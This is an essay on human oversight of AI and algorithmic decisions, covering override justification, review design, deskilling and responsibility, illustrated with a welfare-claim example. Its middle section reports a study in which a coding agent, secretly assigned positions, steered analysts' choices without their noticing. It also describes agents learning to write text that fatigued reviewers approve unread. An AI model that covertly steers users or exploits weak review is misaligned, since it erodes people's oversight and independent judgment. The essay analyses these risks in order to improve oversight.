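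In some decisions, a person's power to overrule the system also matters apart from accuracy. A model may correctly predict that chemotherapy would give a patient the longest life, and the patient may refuse it. The refusal is a choice about treatment, not an estimate of survival, so the model's track record is no argument against it. Officials sometimes have similar powers, for instance to waive a penalty out of compassion. A claimant may have good reason to want an official to hear him and be able to change the outcome, but it doesn't follow that the official's guess about whether he has a job should prevail over a more accurate one from the system. She can listen to him, accept the system's answer about his job and still decide whether to waive the penalty.

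### Decisions with no single right answer

Himmelreich's argument holds only if some answers are better than others and the system finds them more often. Many decisions in expert work don't meet these conditions. An analyst may have two reasonable ways to measure something, and no later event will show which she should have used. If accuracy gives her no reason to defer to the system, it seems natural for her to use her own judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption about experts who hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a whole task by itself. The experts are expected to still make the decisions that matter while the agent does the calculations.

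Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption with 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind Anthropic's post. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommended either extending the service to every farm or discontinuing it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

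The analysts had to make four choices on the way, each between two defensible options:

- whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments for their differences, or the changes in them over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count each farm equally or in proportion to its production

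A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement increased switching by 53 percentage points.

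The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the agent's position made no difference. The study had only one recommendation from each of 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

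The earlier choices could determine the result, so the analysts may not have kept control of it. Suppose the service raises productivity by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones, and that small farms make up 80% of the members but only 20% of production. If each farm counts equally, the average gain is 5%, which clears the board's threshold. If farms are weighted by production, it is 2%, which does not. In the actual study, an exploratory analysis correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four assigned options alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

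Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had chosen, and over half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that none suspected someone had assigned the agent's positions, and that those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

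The agent also improved the work enough that it is hard to recommend doing without it. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), compares analyses done with the agent to analyses done without AI. Without AI, 55% had a serious flaw in the method or the code, and the median time was 90 minutes. With the agent, the figures were 6% and 65 minutes. The coin flips that make the 86% convincing do not apply to this comparison, but the difference is large.

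The study has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, which probably made it more one-sided than usual. They used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

In the farming study, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports more encouraging results for experts. Among 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test, those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. The two results are compatible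 because answers to the hiring test could be invalid, which an expert could catch. In the farming study, both methods were sound, so a careful check for errors would not have exposed the agent's influence on the choice between them.

### Whose reasons are they?

The farming study is a problem for the total-evidence view, which asks the reviewer to weigh the system's output alongside her own reasons. Suppose an analyst has three reasons for measuring yield per hectare and adds the agent's recommendation as a fourth. If she got all three from the agent, she has counted one source four times. Lange's fourth condition has the same weakness. It allows her not to defer when she has independent reasons, but after an hour's work with the agent she may not know which of her reasons are independent.

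Asking the reviewer how much she relied on the system is unlikely to help. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the study that people's own reports of how much they relied on AI do not fully show its influence. The Transmitter describes a similar result from research without AI, in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents' property valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

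A defender of the total-evidence view could reply that a good argument remains good whoever supplied it. People learn most of their reasons from others, and an analyst who accepts a sound case for yield per hectare has done nothing irrational. She may also have had no opinion before. The agent stated its position first on 77% of the choices, and on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. This is a fair defense of each analyst's choice, but the coin flips show that most of the analysts would have accepted the opposite case just as readily, so their agreement was hardly a second opinion. The total-evidence view may still describe correctly how a reviewer ought to reason, but she can't tell by introspection whether she is reasoning that way.

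The loss of second opinions is worse when many people use the same model. In Anthropic's study, coin flips set the agent's positions, so different analysts were pushed in different directions, but an ordinary model tends to favour the same options each time. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same combination of five options, out of 32 possible combinations, in 91% of runs. Suppose 20 departments evaluate similar programmes with that agent, and their analysts follow it at the rate found in the study. On any one choice, about 17 of the 20 will agree. A minister who doesn't know they used the same agent will think that 17 teams of experts reached the same view independently and that the question is settled. If the agent's positions had varied at random, the departments would have split about evenly. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn of this false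 consensus and think it could weaken the independence of safety reviews of AI itself.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) suggests that a department may not be able to restore variety by giving each agent a different point of view. The paper builds on a project in which many teams of researchers analysed whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and the researchers' prior beliefs did much to explain why their results differed. When two AI coding agents were given an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, their average estimates hardly changed. The agents did alter some analytical choices, but not the ones through which the researchers' beliefs had affected their results. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that agents will bend the data to suit their users, but it also means that a few lines of instructions may not reproduce the disagreements among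 human analysts.

### Where an override is best justified

An official has the strongest grounds for overriding the system when she can show that its recommendation rests on a false statement or breaks a rule. If the system recommends stopping payments because of a salary on page 14, and page 15 shows that the employer took the money back, she does not need to ask whether she or the system is more reliable in general. A relevant fact that the system could not have known, such as a document the claimant's sister sent this morning, is nearly as strong a ground. She must be able to show that fact to a colleague, because a general impression of the claimant is more likely to reflect an exception she has imagined.

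The reviewer's case for overruling the system is weaker when the claim falls outside what the department has tested. If the rule on loans changed on Monday and the system learned from last year's decisions, she no longer has a good reason to defer to it. But that doesn't show that the claimant is entitled to the money. She has to find evidence of entitlement herself or pass the claim to someone who can.

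When two answers are equally defensible, overriding the system does not reduce accuracy, and the official responsible for the decision may choose between them. Turner's standard for signing an analysis is reasonable here. He wants to be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An official who cannot say why a competent colleague would decide the other way has probably not made the choice herself. However, it is less fair if claimants with identical circumstances get different results from different officials. When the same choice recurs in many claims, it may be better for the department to settle it once for all of them.

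The weakest reason for an official to override the system is a feeling that it is wrong, based on the same file it used. Himmelreich's argument applies fully here, because the cases that feel clear to her may be the ones she misjudges. The feeling justifies spending her eighteen minutes looking for a supporting fact, but if she finds none, it is a poor reason to override.

She may still be right to reject the recommendation even if she accepts the system's estimate. Suppose she agrees that there is an 80% chance that the £200 is wages above the threshold, and that wrongly stopping payments does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing them. Across 100 such claims, stopping all the payments would do 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm, while continuing them all would do 80. She should therefore continue the payments unless the recommendation has more than a five in six chance (about 83%) of being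 right. In that case she disagrees with the probability at which the department has decided to stop payments. This affects every claim with a similar score, so she should also raise it with whoever set that probability.

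## What working arrangements make review effective?

An official can point to a fact that justifies an override only if she has had time to look for one. If her department gives her 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day, she has 63 seconds for each, without breaks. If she spent eighteen minutes on each, she would finish 23. If she spends ten minutes on the telephone about each of 20 recommendations, she has 35 seconds for each of the other 380.

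Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had assigned to 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The researchers did not measure whether these strategies caught more errors.

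Short of hiring more reviewers, a department can send them fewer cases or change how they handle each one.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick judgments to make them think a decision through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to fields such as medicine and aviation, where it took the form of checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

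| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on those cases than they could alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed good advice less often. Based on the figures, when the system was right, people were right about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note this trade-off. Everyone would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

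The benefit was uneven too. Participants also had to choose the best replacement. When the system was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The smaller increase could be due to chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, so officials may look for ways around them.

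Later results are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forms of forcing on 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric violence, and none reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help the physicians in Schlicker's study either. An official with 63 seconds may type any answer just to see the recommendation.

Asking the official for a first answer is still useful because it leaves a record. If she writes "loan repayment" and changes it to "wages" whenever the system disagrees, an auditor can see the pattern and check how often she was right to change her answer.

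### Showing the best case on both sides

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing still gives the reviewer information about only the option the machine recommended. He proposes that systems help people test hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. For example, an official deciding whether a £200 payment is wages or a loan repayment might see the evidence for each side by side and judge which explanation fits better.

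Showing the official the arguments for and against in two columns, without the system's conclusion, could help her notice a fact that a one-sided explanation would leave out. The debate experiments give this arrangement some support, though mostly where the judge could not read the source material herself. But two columns of equal length can make a weak case look strong. If the system is right 90% of the time and the official picks the better-supported side 75% of the time, hiding the system's conclusion lowers accuracy. The department can reduce this risk by showing how often similar recommendations have been right, and by attaching a page reference to every point so she can check it.

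### Sending only some cases to the reviewer

Suppose 40 of the day's 400 recommendations are wrong. The department sends the official only the 80 about which the system is least confident, and these include 30 of the errors. She now has just over five minutes for each. With 50 correct recommendations and 30 errors, she improves on the system's accuracy if she catches errors at more than 1.67 times the rate at which she overturns correct recommendations. If she reviewed all 400, that ratio would have to exceed 9. The drawback is that nobody reviews the other ten errors.

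Much depends on how the department selects the 80 cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight set-ups of GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples, and their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, referring any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person. The rule would have referred 0.9% of answers from one set-up and 41% from another. In a day of 400 cases, those rates would mean about 4 files and 164 files. The gap arose partly because the procedure sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. A department could make the same mistake without noticing, because the accuracy figures would look normal.

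Sending reviewers only the cases on which several models disagree has a different weakness, because they never see the cases on which the models agree. Those included 191 of Yorke's questions, on which all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders had given another. Leaving out disputed cases can also make a system look more accurate than it is. One set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% when Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight agreed.

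*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, warns against assuming that a system will refer the cases it cannot handle to a person. Systems often fail to detect when they have reached their limits. The department should therefore add some randomly chosen files to those the official reviews, including some the system rated with high confidence, and not tell her which they are.

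### A second reader

Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person checks the decision. The EDPS distinguishes two versions. In one, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the other, each decides without knowing the other's view, so the first judgment can't influence the second.

Two independent readers can help or harm, depending on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the official catches 60% of errors and overturns 10% of correct recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time. Wrongly stopping a payment does five units of harm, and wrongly continuing one does one unit. The results for 1,000 recommendations to stop payments are as follows.

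| Who can override | Errors corrected, of 100 | Correct recommendations overturned, of 900 | Accuracy | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 500 |
| One reader | 60 | 90 | 87.0% | 290 |
| Either of two readers | 84 | 171 | 81.3% | 251 |
| Two readers who agree | 36 | 9 | 92.7% | 329 |

Requiring both readers to agree gives the most accurate decisions, while letting either override does the least harm. A department has to decide which mistakes matter more before choosing a rule.

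These figures assume that the readers err independently. If the second reader always defers to the first, the second reading catches no additional errors. People with the same training and the same misleading file will also tend to make the same mistakes. And if the department adds a second reader to each case without adding staff, each reader has 31 seconds per case instead of 63. The Swedish screening programme avoided this by assigning two readers only to the tenth of mammograms with the highest risk scores.

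### Test cases with known errors

Airport screeners see few real weapons, so their attention can drift. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. The screener learns at once whether she caught each one. A department could do the same for its reviewers, using fictitious claims that carry a wrong AI recommendation.

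Planted cases also measure the reviewer's performance, because the department knows the right answers. If one case in fifty is a plant with a wrong recommendation, an official with 400 cases a day sees 40 plants in a five-day week. Suppose she catches 24. Her true rate of catching such errors is probably between 45% and 75%, so a department should not judge her on one week. The department also needs plants with correct recommendations, because otherwise she could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

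*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that officials who miss planted errors should get a break, a different task or retraining. It also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers may use for other purposes. Officials who fear for their jobs will learn to recognise the planted cases. If the invented claimants all have round-number incomes, for instance, an official can catch every planted error and still miss the real ones. Planted errors can also test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

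### Hearing the claimant

The person affected often knows the fact that would settle the case. For example, she can tell a department that a £200 payment is a loan repayment before anyone has to search three years of bank statements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends simple ways for people to report errors and appeal, and wants reviewers to use the reports to find groups of people for whom the system fails.

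Suppose the department writes to 100 claimants before stopping their payments, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. If 12 of those 20 claimants reply with evidence, the official can correct 12 errors with little searching. The other eight may be ill, afraid of the department, or unable to read the letter. If she treats their silence as an admission, the arrangement works worst for the people who most need a careful review. The replies save her time, which she can use to try to reach the claimants who did not respond.

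### Time and authority

All these arrangements fail if the official cannot act on what she finds. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

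Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, failed in a similar way. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded issuing more notices, and many processed them without proper review. Good reviewers could not have fixed this while the targets remained.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mentions agencies that require written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and thinks researchers should test whether this helps. This requirement may discourage careless overrides, but if approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a meeting, an official with 63 seconds has a strong reason to approve. A fairer rule would require one sentence of justification for either decision.

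A European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending suggests that authority alone does not make review effective. As the EDPS describes it, participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people not review outputs they benefit from.

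### How to tell whether the review is real

Managers and regulators often look at how many recommendations reviewers override, because the figure is easy to collect. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessment in 95% of cases. The officers may have approved without thinking, but perfect reviewers would also have followed it in 95% of cases if it were right 95% of the time.

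Frequent overrides do not prove that review is effective. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which raises detention rates, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges were not rubber-stamping the algorithm's advice, but their overrides made outcomes worse.

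The override rate is more informative when the department also knows the system's error rate. Suppose each decision has only two options and an audit finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong.

- If officials override 2% of recommendations, they have corrected at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right.
- If they override 15%, at least a third of their overrides were mistakes, because there were not enough errors to justify them all.
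- If they override exactly 10%, they may have corrected every error. They would also reach 10% by rejecting cases at random, which would correct only a tenth of the errors.

A mismatch between the two rates can reveal bad review, but the rates can also match when review is bad. To establish that review is good, the department has to know which recommendations the officials rejected and whether they were right. It can check their decisions with planted cases, or by having someone who has not seen the first decision make a fresh one.

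Mitchell and colleagues propose other warning signs. Review times may fall while approval rates stay the same, complicated cases may take no longer than simple ones, or a reviewer may stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. These signs are easy to collect but also easy to fake, since an official whose manager criticises her for working too fast can leave the file open without reading it.

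A more direct test is to give two similar groups of officials the same fictitious file with opposite recommendations. If 80% stop the payments when the recommendation is to stop and 20% stop them when it is to continue, the recommendation alone has changed 60 decisions in every 100. If the officials relied on the evidence in the file, the two percentages would be similar.

### Losing the skill to review

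A department's reviewers may start out capable and lose their skills over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. She concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Operators also get less practice at the work, so they are less prepared to take over when the machine fails.

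The best-known recent evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study of 2025, in which doctors working without AI found growths in fewer patients after AI had come into routine use. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Fatigue from the heavier workload might therefore explain the drop as well as a lack of practice would.

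A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of AI use and found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 examinations. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they used AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the "before" and "after" rates were practically the same once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. So AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they showed no measurable improvement afterwards. The trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill, and most of the doctors did only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI, too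 few to tell us much about the effect of using it for ten years.

Experiments outside medicine show quicker effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Those who had an AI assistant for the earlier problems did worse than the others on later problems without it, and gave up more easily. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such results cover performance immediately afterwards and do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

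Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps and keep asking the user for permission to continue. She has to follow a long plan and judge each step, and after enough requests she approves them without paying attention. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and the agents learn to write that way, which makes later reviews harder.

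One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their general claim about skill also goes further than the colonoscopy evidence, in which one study found a loss of skill and another did not.

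Officials can regularly decide cases without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This takes little enough effort to justify on weak evidence. But if an official is right 75% of the time alone and the system is right 90% of the time, she should not practise on live claims, because more claimants would receive wrong decisions. She can instead work on closed files whose correct outcome the department knows, and then see where she went wrong. That feedback matters because people may carry a system's mistakes into their own work. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had used a biased system kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

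### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Even if a department adopted all these arrangements, Green would object to using them to justify introducing a doubtful system. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they make matters worse. When people worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the government promises that a person will check its output. This quietens the critics and the algorithm goes into use, but the worry is still justified if people cannot check the output reliably. When something goes wrong, the department can blame the official who approved the decision.

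Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The city's police chief and the companies that built the system blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved some blame, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

He concludes that if policymakers do not trust an algorithm unless people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it. Better reviewers would not fully answer this argument, because some uses would be unjust even if every output were accurate. Effective review might make those uses harder to oppose.

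Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in two stages before using it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the system is suitable. The proposal rules out uses that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm might calculate largely by itself whether earnings exceed a threshold, while an unreliable one should have no part in deciding whether to waive a penalty out of compassion. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must show by experiment that the combination improves decisions, testing laypeople first and then the staff who will use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews this justification and can refuse permission. Green's model is a 2018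 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Green's argument is convincing against using human review to excuse a bad system. It is weaker when a department has tested the whole procedure, including the reviewers, and found that it works. The Swedish screening trial is close to the evidence he asks for. But few departments could run a trial on 100,000 people, and a small experiment with volunteers may not predict what officials do after a year of reviewing 400 cases a day. Green therefore also wants agencies to keep monitoring overrides once a system is in use. Approving a system cannot replace reviewing individual cases, because no council can know in advance that one claimant's sister is repaying a loan.

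### What a sample can establish

A department can estimate how often its system is wrong by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases instead of checking every decision. In a month of 20 working days, the official with 400 cases a day spends 140 hours glancing at 8,000 files. Investigating 300 of them for 18 minutes each would take 90 hours.

If the investigators find no errors in the 300, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even smaller. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 80 wrong decisions among the month's 8,000.

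A smaller sample is enough to show that a problem exists. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* cases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 149 cases. If the department found one error among 149, it would know that the system is fallible, but not whether the true error rate is 0.1% or 3%.

Random samples can miss errors that fall on a small group. Suppose 1% of claimants are foster carers and the system is wrong about half of them. These errors affect only 0.5% of all cases, so a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. Even if one or two turn up, the sample will include only about three foster carers, too few to reveal the pattern. To test the system on foster carers to the same standard, the department would need 300 cases from that group. It also has to know that the group is worth testing, and the first sign may be complaints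 from claimants.

Investigators also find only the errors they can recognise. If they notice 60% of the errors in the files they examine, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the true rate is below about 1.7%, not 1%. If they all wrongly believe that loan repayments count as earnings, they will pass every case in which the system makes the same mistake, however large the sample. Where nobody can establish the right answer, they can measure only how often they disagree with the system.

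The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, so the harm may already be done. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, and using the findings to correct the system. The department also has to search the other 7,700 files for similar errors.

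## Who is responsible, and what is owed to the person affected?

If 80 of a department's 8,000 decisions in a month are wrong, some people will lose money because of errors nobody has found. Suppose the claimant with the £200 deposits is one of them. The department stopped his payments, and his sister's loan agreement turned up only after he had fallen behind with his rent. The department can repay him without deciding whose fault it was, but whom he may blame and what explanation he can demand are harder questions.

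### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a learning machine causes harm, it may not be fair to blame anyone. He holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and has enough control to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operator of a more complicated machine learns from its manual what to expect, and she accepts responsibility for its behavior by switching it on.

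Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

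In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the idea that a human reviewer could fill the responsibility gap. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He argues that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. But checking can be much quicker than deciding. If the system marks the suspicious cells, one pathologist may be able to check far more slides than she could read from scratch. His argument is more convincing for decisions that take as long to check as to make.

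The benefits official has control if she can reject a recommendation. Most of what she needs to know is about the claimant, and she can learn it without reconstructing the model's reasoning. If the bank statement labelled each deposit "loan" and she had time to read it but did not, she is as much to blame as she would be for approving a colleague's careless work. If neither the file nor a phone call would have revealed the loan, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it.

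The department is in a different position because it knew that about one recommendation in ten was wrong, though not which ones. Matthias denies that statistics help here, since a good average does not rule out errors. But a firm that sells a drug knowing that one patient in a thousand will react badly is responsible for taking that risk, even though it cannot predict which patients will be harmed. It should at least warn people and compensate those it harms. Matthias himself allows that the lift's manufacturer might be at fault for failing to advertise its dangers. So the department can be responsible for using the model at that error rate, even when no individual is to blame for the mistake about this claimant.

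### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent such gaps by specifying the control that people must keep. They write mainly about weapons but intend their account to apply more widely. It sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system satisfies tracking if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, if a military officer uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target, the method should report children if they are there and not otherwise. A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the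 background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The "system" here includes the people who operate it. Suppose the model would recommend stopping the payments whether the £200 was wages or a loan repayment. If the official would call the sister, learn that the money repaid a loan, and reject the recommendation, then the model and the official together track the relevant fact, even though the official cannot follow the model's reasoning. They do not track it if the official has 35 seconds and would approve the recommendation either way. A department can test this by giving officials two versions of a file that differ only in that fact.

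Designers can do some of this work for her. They could add a question about family loans to the claim form. They could also keep the system away from cases it handles badly, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for self-driving cars, which could be given lanes without cyclists or pedestrians. But designers cannot anticipate every relevant fact, so someone still has to be able to respond when a letter arrives with one they missed.

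Tracking does not guarantee good decisions, because people can have bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. Similarly, a benefits model that wrongly refuses claimants might track the reasons of a minister who wants to cut spending whatever the consequences.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The official can meet this condition without reconstructing individual decisions. She has to know what the model is for and that it often misreads identical deposits, and to regard the resulting decisions as hers.

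Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do their duty. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a later accident, even if he could not prevent it by then. He also relies on engineers and inspectors, so if they failed him, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers must make such checks feasible. On this view, the official should ask about the model's known errors before she starts reviewing, and if the department conceals them, it is responsible for mistakes she could otherwise have caught.

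The tracing condition fails when different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will make the important decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Unlike the unpredictability that worried Matthias, this is a gap an institution can close, by training the commanders and making the programmers answerable for what they tell the commanders.

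Tracing is a weak requirement in one respect, because it needs only one person. A chief engineer who understands the benefits model and accepts responsibility for its effects could satisfy it for all 8,000 decisions without seeing a claim. She could answer for the design but would be unable to tell the claimant why nobody telephoned his sister.

### The nearest human

An institution can also be too quick to name a responsible person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

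One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, made errors that stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish acknowledges the mistakes but points out that automation had shaped the situation and left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

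A reviewer's control depends partly on what the system lets her do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner. The driver may only accept or reject one route, may choose among several, or may answer questions and change the plan as it develops. They recommend the most involved arrangement where safety matters, but argue that the more a person can steer a process, the harder it is to predict and explain. They also warn against scapegoating people for failures outside their control. An official who can only approve or reject a recommendation has less to answer for than one who can also change its assumptions.

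The usual reply to Elish is that a person who accepts the role accepts the responsibility. Matthias says much the same about an operator who switches on an ordinary machine. The reply has some force, since an official who is paid to check claims and approves them without opening them can hardly complain that the model misled her. She should also warn the department if she notices the model keeps misreading loans, even if she cannot fix it.

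But an official can accept a job and still be unable to do it in the time she has. If she phones about 20 of the day's 400 claims, chosen at random, she will on average reach two of the 40 wrong ones. If she cannot spot the other 38 in the 35 seconds left for each file, she misses them for lack of time, and whoever set the workload is more responsible than she is. The argument that she accepted the job is stronger for a senior reviewer who can refuse to sign, demand more time or suspend the system without losing her job.

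### The right to an explanation

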